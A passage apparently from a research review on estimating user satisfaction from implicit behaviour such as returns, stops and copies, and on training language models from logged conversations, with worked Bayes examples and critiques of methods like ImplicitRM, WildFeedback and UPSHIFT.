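Even if the whole gap is real, whether a particular user returns is very weak evidence of whether the response was helpful. Suppose 60% of users return within a day of a helpful response and 56.8% within a day of an unhelpful one. If 20% of all responses are unhelpful, as in Apple's sample, then 21% of the users who don't return within a day had an unhelpful response, compared with 19% of those who do.

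The same gap can be useful for comparing averages across very large groups. If a new version of the assistant halved the share of unhelpful responses to 10%, the share of users returning within a day would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. An A/B test would need about 370,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so a smaller test could easily miss a large improvement.

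How soon a user returns is more informative when combined with what they say on returning. Two people might each leave after getting a recipe for custard, so that their sessions end with the same event. One comes back ten minutes later to ask why it has curdled, which suggests that something went wrong. The other comes back the next evening for a soup recipe, which suggests that they still find the assistant worth asking. But someone who got good help with an annual tax form may have no reason to return for a year.

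### People and sessions missing from the data

Users who stay away also distort later measurements. If a company surveys only its active users, it misses some of the people it disappointed. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied ones are 30 percentage points less likely to return. In the simplest case, all 60 satisfied users out of 100 come back and 12 of the 40 dissatisfied ones don't. The company then surveys 88 users, of whom 60, or 68%, are satisfied.

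A gap of 30 points is almost ten times the largest one that Apple measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, the survey result would be 60.8%, which is nearly correct. The error could still grow over months if some dissatisfied users leave permanently.

The users who remain may also stop asking for things that don't work. In a second sample of 5,000 people, Xiu and colleagues measured how unusual the wording of each request was. New users' requests scored 30% higher than existing users' in the first month, and the gap then gradually narrowed. Users who soon dropped out had made more unusual requests than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to respond unhelpfully to unusual requests as to ordinary ones. The assistant's measured success rate can therefore rise without the assistant improving, as people leave or learn to keep to requests it handles well.

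In SWE-chat, whole sessions are missing, because a session's record may never reach the dataset if the programmer throws away everything the agent wrote. The average success score of 73.2 therefore covers only the captured sessions. If a share *a* of all sessions is missing and those sessions have an average score of *m*, the true average is

73.2 × (1 − *a*) + *m* × *a*.

Baumann and colleagues assume that *m* is zero and try three values of *a*. The last column of the table shows what happens if half of the missing sessions were successful instead.

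| Missing share of all sessions | Missing sessions per 18,000 captured | Average if missing sessions score 0 | Average if missing sessions score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 4,500 | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| 30% | about 7,700 | 51.2 | 66.2 |

Zero is the most pessimistic assumption for the missing sessions, and probably too harsh. Requests to understand existing code make up 18.2% of the prompts in SWE-chat, more than any other specific kind. A programmer who gets a good explanation and decides to change nothing has no code to commit, so some of the missing sessions may be good abandonments.

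Missing sessions can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent A averages 75 in its captured sessions and agent B averages 70, but 30% of A's sessions are missing and 10% of B's. If the missing sessions all failed and would have scored 0, the true averages are 52.5 for A and 63 for B. A looks better because its users discarded more of its failures. A company that runs its own agent can avoid some of this error by recording every session when it starts, so it at least knows how many are missing from its scores.

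## Estimating satisfaction from an ambiguous action

A company that logs every stop, retry and copy still has to decide how much each one should change its estimate of whether an answer was good. It can calculate this exactly with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if it knows how often answers are bad and how often users take each action after bad answers and after good ones. Behaviour logs usually contain none of these numbers, so the company has to assume them or get them another way.

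### How much a stop changes the odds

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of a chat assistant's answers are bad, and users stop 25% of the bad answers and 3% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they stop 50 of the 200 bad ones and 24 of the 800 good ones, or 7.4% of the total. Bayes' rule then gives

P(bad | stop) = P(stop | bad) × P(bad) / P(stop) = 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.074 ≈ 0.68.

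A stopped answer therefore has a 68% probability of being bad, while an answer that finishes has a 16% probability (150 of 926), not much lower than the 20% the company started with. Users let three-quarters of the bad answers finish, so the lack of a stop is only weak evidence that an answer is good.

Now suppose some users also stop answers because they have read enough, which raises the share of good answers they stop to 10%. They still stop 50 bad answers but also stop 80 good ones, so the probability that a stopped answer is bad falls to 38%. A company that labelled every stopped answer as bad would now be wrong 62% of the time.

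A stop multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by the ratio of the stop rate for bad answers to the stop rate for good ones. If users stop 25% of bad answers and 3% of good ones, a stop multiplies those odds by 8.3. If they stop 10% of good ones instead, it multiplies them by only 2.5.

### Separating preference from propensity

Wang and colleagues try to work out such rates from the log itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on actions such as copying. It starts from the equation

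*Y* = *Y*\* · *T*.

*Y* is 1 if the log shows a copy, *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, and *T* is 1 if the user was inclined to act on their opinion. A copy appears only if both *Y*\* and *T* are 1. The values of *Y*\* and *T* divide answers into four groups. In the examples, someone has asked for a packing list.

| Group | *Y*\* | *T* | *Y* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | The user likes the list and pastes it into their notes. |
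| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | The user likes the list and packs while reading it on the screen. |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | The user would have pasted a good list but dislikes this one. |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | The user dislikes the list and wouldn't have copied a good one either. |

The log identifies only the positive and active group, because the other three all look like a missing copy. ImplicitRM therefore estimates how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each. It uses two small neural networks on top of a language model that converts the message and answer into numbers. One network estimates *p*, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates *t*, the probability that the user was inclined to act. Leaving out a small constant in the published formulas, the probabilities for an uncopied answer are

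- positive and passive: *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)
- negative and active: (1 − *p*)*t* / (1 − *pt*)
- negative and passive: (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

This is Bayes' rule again, with 1 − *pt* as the probability of no copy. Suppose *p* is 60% for two uncopied answers. If the first answers a factual question and *t* is 90%, the probability that the user liked it is only 13%. If the second is part of an open-ended chat and *t* is 5%, the probability is 59%, so the missing copy barely changes the estimate.

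Training repeats the following steps:

1. The two networks estimate *p* and *t* for a batch of answers.
2. The program uses these estimates to calculate the group probabilities. A copied answer belongs to the positive and active group with certainty.
3. The program holds the group probabilities fixed for the rest of the round.
4. It adjusts the first network so that *p* moves towards the combined probability of the two positive groups, and the second so that *t* moves towards that of the two active groups.
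5. It takes the next batch and starts again with the adjusted networks.

After training, the first network serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is *unbiased* if the group probabilities are correct. That is, the error the first network minimises is on average the same as if it were calculated from every user's true opinion. Their derivation also assumes that, for a given message and answer, a user's inclination to act doesn't depend on whether they like the answer.

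The condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities come from *p* and *t*, the quantities the program must learn. The proof shows that training has the right target once the probabilities are correct, but it doesn't show that training will make them correct.

### Results with simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated rather than real copies. They took three datasets of answers rated by people or GPT-4 and split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked. They then simulated users who copied some of the liked answers, trained the reward models on those copies, and checked the predictions against the hidden ratings. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that each method explained.

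| Dataset | What the rating measured | Every uncopied answer counts as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, according to GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of ImplicitRM's improvement comes from not assuming that users dislike every answer they don't copy. Several older methods also avoid that assumption. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is small, and a competitor, SelectMix, had a lower average error on two of the datasets. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method also shrinks as copying becomes more common. On UltraFeedback, the gap in *R*² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

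The simulation was also simpler than real use. According to the paper's appendix, a simulated user's chance of acting depended only on whether they liked the answer, so users were equally likely to copy any answer they liked. The test therefore seems to leave out the difference between factual questions and open-ended chat, which was a main reason for developing the method.

When Wang and colleagues stopped the second network from learning, *R*² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that propensity varied between answers, but a network that output the same wrong value for every answer could have caused the same drop.

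They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two assistants and tested them with harmful requests. On HarmBench, one of three safety tests, one assistant scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing method and 0.84 with the simplest reward model.

This result depends on simulated users who copy only harmless answers. A real person who asks for malware would probably copy the malware and ignore a refusal, much as some users in the LMSYS conversations praised models for breaking safety rules. The test shows that ImplicitRM can recover hidden safety ratings, but what real users copy might not indicate whether an answer is safe.

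### Different explanations for the same copy rate

Suppose users copy 30% of an assistant's answers, and copy only answers that satisfy them. That rate is then the share of answers that satisfy users multiplied by the share of those answers that they copy. Many combinations would produce 30%. For example, users could be satisfied with 60% of answers and copy half of those.

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who copy | Copy rate |
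|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 33% | 30% |

A larger log would measure the 30% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is true. Satisfaction is not *identifiable* here, in the statistical sense that even unlimited data of this kind couldn't determine it.

ImplicitRM's training loop has the same problem. Suppose the networks start with *p* = 60% and *t* = 50% for every answer. The program counts all the copied answers as liked, along with 43% of the other 70%. That adds up to 60%, so its estimate stays the same. If it starts with *p* = 30% and *t* = 100%, it counts only the copied answers as liked and stays at 30%. The two networks could swap roles without affecting how well they fit the log, because *p* × *t* equals *t* × *p*.

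Comparing different kinds of answers can help, but only with an extra assumption. For example, if a company assumed that topic affects how often people copy answers but not how satisfied they are, it could attribute any difference in copying rates between topics to people's propensity to copy. If the assistant is actually worse at some topics, that assumption would hide its failures.

A company that only wants to rank answers doesn't need to know how likely satisfied users are to copy an answer, as long as that likelihood is the same for every kind of answer. The answers with the highest copy rates are then also the ones that satisfy the most people. The ranking goes wrong when the likelihood varies, for example if the company compares code that people paste into a file with advice that they only read.

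### Actions by satisfied and dissatisfied users

ImplicitRM also assumes that only satisfied users copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores accidental clicks. People also copy code to test it and then find that it doesn't work, or copy a ridiculous answer to show a friend. Still, a copy is probably a good sign most of the time.

Not everyone who stops an answer is dissatisfied, since some people interrupt because they have enough help or want to take over. Retries and departures are similarly ambiguous, because some people regenerate out of curiosity and others leave because they already have what they need, which is known as good abandonment.

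If satisfied users stop answers too, the company has three unknown numbers to estimate instead of two. In the second version of the example, 20% of answers are bad, and users stop 25% of those and 10% of the good ones, for a total of 13%. The total would also be 13% if half of all answers were bad and users stopped 24% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A stopped answer would then have a 92% chance of being bad, instead of 38%.

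### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

A company can learn more by testing interface changes on randomly chosen users. Suppose half of its users see a larger copy button, and their copy rate rises from 30% to 45%. The answers are the same, so satisfaction should be too. If only satisfied users copy, at least 45% of users must be satisfied, which rules out the first two rows of the table. The test doesn't distinguish between satisfaction rates of 60% and 90%, and its result would be misleading if the larger button mainly caused accidental clicks.

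Layout can affect behaviour. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded paid participants' mouse and eye movements as they read answers from language models. When two answers appeared side by side, people read through the left one faster. The website chose the models at random, so the difference probably came from the position rather than the answers.

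Asking a small random sample of users is more direct. Suppose 400 reply, 240 of them are satisfied, and 120 of those copied the answer. The company can estimate that about 60% of users are satisfied, give or take 5 percentage points, and that about half of satisfied users copy, give or take 6 points. It would have to repeat this for each main type of conversation, and the results could still be wrong if many of those asked don't reply.

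Voluntary ratings cannot replace a random sample. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues studied an Amazon chatbot whose users rated only about 3% of answers, mostly with a thumbs-down. They trained a model on the rated answers to predict users' ratings from six automatic quality scores, then applied it to the unrated answers as well.

The two methods gave conflicting results on whether an update had improved the chatbot. Across all questions, the users' own ratings suggested an improvement of 0.164, while the model estimated a decline of 0.059. For the topic the update was meant to improve, both showed a decline, of 0.362 in the ratings and 0.029 in the model's estimates.

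Zhao and colleagues think the model's estimates are smaller because it corrects for who chooses to rate. But a model that can barely predict ratings would also estimate small changes, and this one was trained on ratings from the same volunteers. The improvement across all questions is also doubtful because it is based on only 134 ratings. In the full monthly counts, the share of positive ratings fell from 17% to 15%.

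Comparing users with their own past behaviour can also help. Suppose Ana stops 40% of bad answers and 30% of good ones, while Ben stops 10% of bad ones and 0.5% of good ones. If 20% of answers are bad, an answer Ana stops has a 25% chance of being bad, and one Ben stops has an 83% chance. A company can't see these separate rates, but it can see that Ana stops about a third of all answers and Ben very few, and give Ana's stops less weight. But someone who stops often may be getting many bad answers.

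Explicit ratings have the same problem. In Chang and colleagues' study, a program built to predict participants' scores for single answers explained only about 5% of the variation. The researchers noticed that participants tended to score generously or harshly and rarely changed their score within a session. Asking participants to compare two answers avoids this, because the same person judges both.

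The events around a stop can be even more useful. In the example with 130 stopped answers, suppose 80% of users who stop a bad answer then rephrase their request, compared with 10% of those who stop a good one. A stopped answer then has an 83% probability of being bad if the user rephrases (40 of 48) and a 12% probability if they don't (10 of 82). Events before the stop matter too, because a user who stops an answer before its first sentence is complete can't have read enough to be satisfied.

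### Satisfaction classifiers

Language models can read this context in far more conversations than people could. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early method from Microsoft. The researchers started with Bing Copilot conversations that users had marked as good or bad by clicking. GPT-4 listed up to three reasons for each user's verdict, then condensed the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To judge a new conversation, GPT-4 scored each sign 0 if absent and 1 to 10 if present, depending on its importance. The final score was the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

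This method agreed with the users' clicks in 78.4% of conversations, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4 without the learned signs. Two older methods scored 69.5%, but their other results suggest that they gave the same verdict every time, which would put this method about nine points above a constant guess. Developers can also use the learned signs to see why a conversation got its score, which they can't do with a verdict alone. But the clicks come only from people who chose to rate, so the method may be less accurate for everyone else.

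*WildFeedback* (2024) used similar signs to find satisfied users in chat logs. It reports that GPT-4 was right 91.7% of the time, but only about 73% of the messages GPT-4 labelled as satisfied were correctly labelled, and it found about 73% of the messages that expressed satisfaction. These figures imply that about 15% of messages expressed satisfaction, so labelling every message as not satisfied would have been right about 85% of the time.

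Newer work builds on these ideas. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses learned signs as a baseline. *BoRP* (2026) rates users' acceptance of an answer from 1 to 5, with 4 for a logical follow-up question and 5 for strong praise. On that scale, the user who thanked the assistant for naming the wrong refundable ticket and asked how to book it would probably score at least 4.

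Asking a language model directly how satisfied a user was can work badly. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), the model's predictions of people's satisfaction ratings were worse than always guessing the average, and adjusting its answers to each judge's habits helped only a little. The researchers then asked the model eight narrower questions and trained a program to combine the answers. The program's error was about half that of guessing the average. A company using this method would still need some ratings from people to train the program.

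*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest check against users' own ratings. GPT-5 read the user's next message, if there was one, and labelled the interaction good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

In a test on 149 public messages, the classifier's agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly better, at 0.20. They saw what the user wrote next but not the assistant's answer, so they had little evidence to judge from. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is hard to infer from text alone.

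They also compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings, 86% of which were positive, almost the reverse of the Amazon chatbot's ratings. The next message after a thumbs-up was 9.5 times as likely to get a good label as a bad one, while after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally likely. Thumbs-downs were so rare that fewer than half of the bad labels in this sample could have followed one. A bad label is therefore too unreliable for a company to treat as a complaint, although the message before it is much more likely than the usual 14% to have received a thumbs-down.

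The trend may be more reliable than the individual labels, as long as the classifier's mistakes stay the same over time. But the ratio also depends on what people use ChatGPT for. It was above seven for self-expression, such as chatting about relationships, and 2.7 for technical help. If more people used ChatGPT for self-expression, the overall ratio would rise even if the answers stayed the same.

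### Mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues avoided missing ratings by requiring participants to judge every answer. Fifty-nine paid workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. For 695 questions, they saw answers from two language models and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where the person was looking.

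The researchers then trained programs to predict which answer each person had preferred.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training | 53.0% |
| Text only, best trained model | 55.8% |
| Eye movements and text length, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Mouse movements and text length, without the eyes | 62.7% |
| Mouse movements, eye movements and text length | 64.2% |

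People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse was especially useful for long answers, because people had to move it to the text to scroll. With short answers, the mouse often didn't follow the eyes, and the program relied more on the webcam.

The 64.2% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the answers they later used for testing. Accuracy was 60.7% when they included every measurement. The participants also knew they would have to choose between the answers, so they may have read them more carefully than ordinary users would.

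The researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions from mouse movements raised it by 0.35. Adding eye movements produced the most accurate predictions but reduced the improvement to 0.19, perhaps because webcam data is noisy.

In a small check on 30 questions, human judges preferred the model trained with both mouse and eye movements to its untrained version. The check didn't include the mouse-only version, which had improved the most.

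Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one can't score an answer without a recording of how someone read it. A company could use it to build preference pairs from past conversations, but would have to show any new answers to users before scoring them.

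## Training on logged conversations

Once a company has decided what its users' reactions mean, it can use them to train the assistant. Some methods reduce each reaction to a label, such as good or bad, and train on the labelled answers. Others also use what the user wrote. If a user complains, "Chicken isn't vegetarian. Use beans," the first kind of method records only that the answer was bad, while the second can also train the assistant on the correction.

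### Turning replies into labels

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested the first approach in a game. A person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes them in writing, and the model selects or deselects shapes. They win if the model has selected exactly the targets within 20 turns.

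The researchers repeated these steps for up to six rounds:

1. Paid players play about 330 games with the current model.
2. The original model, without the game training, reads the text of each game. It labels each selection positive or negative according to what the player wrote next.
3. The researchers retrain the playing model on the selections labelled positive in all rounds so far.

If the player writes "try again", for example, the last selection was probably wrong, and if the player goes on to describe another shape, the selection was probably right. The labelling model can recognise this without seeing the shapes, so it can judge moves in a game it plays badly.

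The share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. Progress stalled in rounds four and five before resuming in round six. Players might have become better at describing shapes, so Chen and colleagues brought back the initial model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, so practice by the players explains almost none of the improvement.

Variants that also trained on the negative labels did worse. Learning that one selection was wrong doesn't help much when many others are possible. The positive labels were fairly reliable, partly because the labelling model was instructed to choose "negative" when a reply sounded neutral. When it labelled a selection positive, human annotators found the player's reaction positive or neutral over 90% of the time.

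The game suits this method unusually well, because players can see at once whether a selection is right and have to keep writing until they win. The last selection in each game still gets no label, because no message follows it. Chen and colleagues expect that the model lost some of its general abilities as it specialised in the game.

### When a model learns from polite users

Kongsilp (2026) ran a similar loop for longer in *Learning through Discernment*, with simulated users who were sometimes polite about failures. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night, a judge chose which attempts the model should learn to repeat. Most of the 127 runs lasted two weeks, and some lasted a year.

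Kongsilp compared several judges. One knew the true result of each purchase, and another was the model itself, which reviewed its own attempt and the user's words. A third, the reader, was a separate small model that saw the request and the user's reaction but not the purchase. It scored each attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0, or gave no score if the reaction was unclear. Only attempts that scored 80 or 100 became lessons.

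Models started at about 13 to 15 out of 100 on a test of 50 other shopping tasks.

| Judge | Test score over time |
|---|---|
| The true result | 64 after two weeks and 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 52 after six days, 15 after two weeks and 5 after a year (average of five runs) |
| Second version of the reader | Two runs reached 55 and 57 in two weeks, and three fell to 0–3 after the first night |
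| Third version of the reader | Four runs had 53–60 after two weeks and 9–22 after 60 days, and one fell to 0 |

The three runs that collapsed under the second reader had each learned on the first night from one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up. In one, the user asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader scored this reaction 100, so the model trained on the failed attempt.

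A few such lessons did so much damage because the main skill in this test was completing a purchase. The model bought something in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true results. A failed attempt could also last 15 steps, and each step counted as a separate training example, so one failure could outweigh several quick purchases. Kongsilp later gave each attempt the same total weight and waited for five new lessons before training the model, but two of five runs still collapsed.

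The third reader checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. This is not an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the third reader after seeing the earlier failure and put an almost identical example in its labelling guide.

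The stricter reader also left the model with only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true result. Over 90% of the lessons in the four surviving runs were correct, but the runs' scores declined. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Having too few lessons may be part of the reason, although some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end with lower scores when failures made up a larger share of their lessons (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all runs start at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never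 received a lesson.

### What the reader does with silence and leaving

The third reader gives no score when a user stops responding or moves on to another request without comment. This avoids confusing good abandonment with giving up, but the simulation barely tests whether scoring nothing in these cases is the best policy.

In the runs with more realistic users, the simulated user has a 20% chance of staying silent after any result, before an adjustment for personality. Silence therefore contains almost no information about the result, and ignoring it does no harm. Real people may go silent more often after some results than others.

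In this simulation, the user moves on without comment only after a purchase that scores at least 75 out of 100, so counting this as success would have given the model more examples to learn from without including any failures. The user gives up only after the model has bought nothing or the wrong product, so giving up is reliable evidence of failure. The third reader normally treats both behaviours as unclear, which makes more sense with real users, who can also move on after a bad answer.

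Kongsilp also tested the third reader on *τ²-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The customer usually sends the last message but can't see whether the agent changed the booking correctly. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and thanked the agent, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but it scored the attempt 100 and accepted a failed attempt as a lesson. Failed attempts made up 80% of all the lessons it accepted.

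A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23% of the test tasks before learning from these customers and 4% after 30 days. But models trained on true results also fell, from 23% to 13%, so misplaced thanks can't explain the whole decline. With only three runs in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised: models that learned from the customers completed 2%, and those trained on true results completed 35%.

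### Rewriting the answer to suit the user

A written complaint can help produce a better answer, not just a label. *WildFeedback* applied this approach to 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 found 27,711 messages that expressed dissatisfaction and 8,186 that expressed satisfaction. It then summarised what each user seemed to want, for example "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer using that summary as an instruction. The new answer and the one the user had disliked formed a preference pair. This version of the dataset contains 20,281 pairs.

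The new answers, written to suit the user, aren't always better. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 as a judge did not reliably prefer them. When the researchers gave it the summary of the user's preferences as a checklist, it preferred more than 70% of the new answers written by GPT-4, but only about half of those written by smaller models. The same summary had guided the new answers, so this mainly tests whether they followed it. If GPT-4 misunderstood the user, both the answer and the test contain the same mistake.

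*WildFeedback* reports that models trained on these pairs improved on standard benchmarks and on its checklist test. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that rewritten answers helped on short questions but hurt on long, detailed requests, which suggests that such gains depend on the test.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds information about each user to the training data. A model reads the user's earlier messages and lists up to five preferences, which the paper calls a persona. If, for example, the user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained about its length, the model rewrites the essay to address the complaint. The assistant trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, together with the persona.

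The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model for this step. Let *x* be the conversation, *p* the persona, *y*⁺ the rewrite and *y*⁻ the original answer. Training adjusts the assistant π to increase

log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)) − log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*)) ] ).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before training, and β controls how sharply the formula separates the two answers. The formula has the same structure as the one for reward models, but each answer's score is how much more likely the assistant is than π₀ to write it.

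Jin and colleagues compared the trained assistants with the original ChatGPT answers in WildChat. A language model judged which answer the user would have preferred.

| Assistant | Comparisons won against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the old answer or the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with both | 52.0% |

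About 14 of the 20 percentage points gained therefore didn't require the user's reaction. Filtering the pairs also mattered. An existing reward model, given the persona, removed rewrites that scored lower than the original, and further rules removed pairs that seemed to come from poor requests. In a separate comparison, training improved the win rate by only 2.5 points without the filtering and by 23.4 with it. Much of the benefit may come from preferences the reward model had learned elsewhere.

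Ten people also compared answers on 50 turns each, and preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. However, they were judging other people's conversations rather than their own.

Another weakness is that the complaints were written about different answers from those in the training data. Jin and colleagues kept the WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from Llama, the model they wanted to train. If a user told ChatGPT that its essay was too short, but Llama's essay was the right length, the training data would contain a complaint about a fault that Llama's essay didn't have.

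### Comparing the model's predictions before and after the reply

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) measure how much the user's reply changes the probability the model assigns to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in its existing answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.

One of their examples starts with the request "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Training then takes four steps:

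1. The program calculates how likely the model was to write each token of the answer, given only the request.
2. It adds the user's objection to the request, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide.
3. It calculates the probability of each token in the same answer again.
4. It adjusts the model to make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell. The adjustment applies to the original request, without the objection.

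For token *yᵢ*, the signal is

*Aᵢ* = log( π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ),

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's next message and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before the token. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens could give these results:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | *Aᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|
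| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| , | 60% | 6% | −2.30 |
| water | 70% | 35% | −0.69 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because that is where the answer breaks the instruction. "YES" gets a small reward even though the answer drew a complaint, whereas a single "bad" label would have penalised both.

An unrelated reply has little effect. When someone asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 × 4, the values of *Aᵢ* were close to zero. This keeps the model from learning much from ordinary next requests that a classifier might mistake for complaints, but it also means the model learns little when a satisfied user changes the subject.

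The method has more trouble with users who change their minds. In another example, a user gets a draft email and asks for a formal version, and the method penalises informal words such as "Hey". Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as the model learning to write work emails more formally. But if the user had at first wanted an informal email, the model would wrongly learn to avoid informal words.

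The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's hidden satisfaction. The proof assumes that the model applies Bayes' rule, as if it were inferring which answer the user was replying to. Under that assumption, the objection "I said YES or NO only" should make the longer answer more likely, because people rarely write it after a one-word answer. In the example, the objection makes the longer answer less likely because the model treats it as an instruction. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

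Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on about 14,000 conversations that the *WildFeedback* researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They repeated the training with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
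| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are modest, and some disappear when the model trains on random conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Training it simply to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit didn't come from copying the older ChatGPT models that wrote those answers.

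The method adapted much faster to simulated users with fixed tastes. After 50 replies from a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the untrained one in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. These users gave feedback only on style and tended to state it plainly, so the model would probably learn more slowly from real users. The same model simulated the users and judged the results.

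### Steering a frozen model

Training one model on everybody's reactions can give some users answers that suit others. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and stores a separate adjustment for each user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers while it writes. UPSHIFT compares the numbers for the first answer in a session with those for an answer written after the user's follow-ups.

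In the best-performing version, *h*ₛ,first is the average over all tokens in the first answer of session *s*, and *h*ₛ,last is the average for the last answer. Over *S* sessions, the user's adjustment is

*v* = (1/*S*) Σₛ (*h*ₛ,last − *h*ₛ,first).

When the user asks something new, the program adds α*v* to the model's internal numbers as the model writes, where α sets the strength. If someone asks for shorter answers about taxes, football and cooking, the differences in subject should largely cancel out, leaving the change towards brevity. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

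Wang and colleagues created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 four-round conversations with a model. They then tested the steering adjustments on new topics. A language model given the simulated user's profile compared the answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. On Qwen3-8B, the rating rose from 1364 without steering to 1605 with the best setting. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the steered model should score about 80% against the unsteered one, counting draws as half.

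Much of this improvement may not come from personalization. The researchers also tested other users' adjustments on five users. On the same model, the user's own adjustment did better by only 32 to 72 Elo points, or an expected score of 55% to 60%. The other users' adjustments may also have improved the answers, perhaps because most simulated users asked for similar changes, such as more detail.

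UPSHIFT also assumes that later answers suit the user better than the first one. If the user asks for a recipe and then for a shopping list, the difference between the answers reflects the next step in the task rather than a lasting preference. Averaging removes such differences only if they vary between sessions. One fixed adjustment can't represent someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about law. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company can't use it with models available to it only through a text service.

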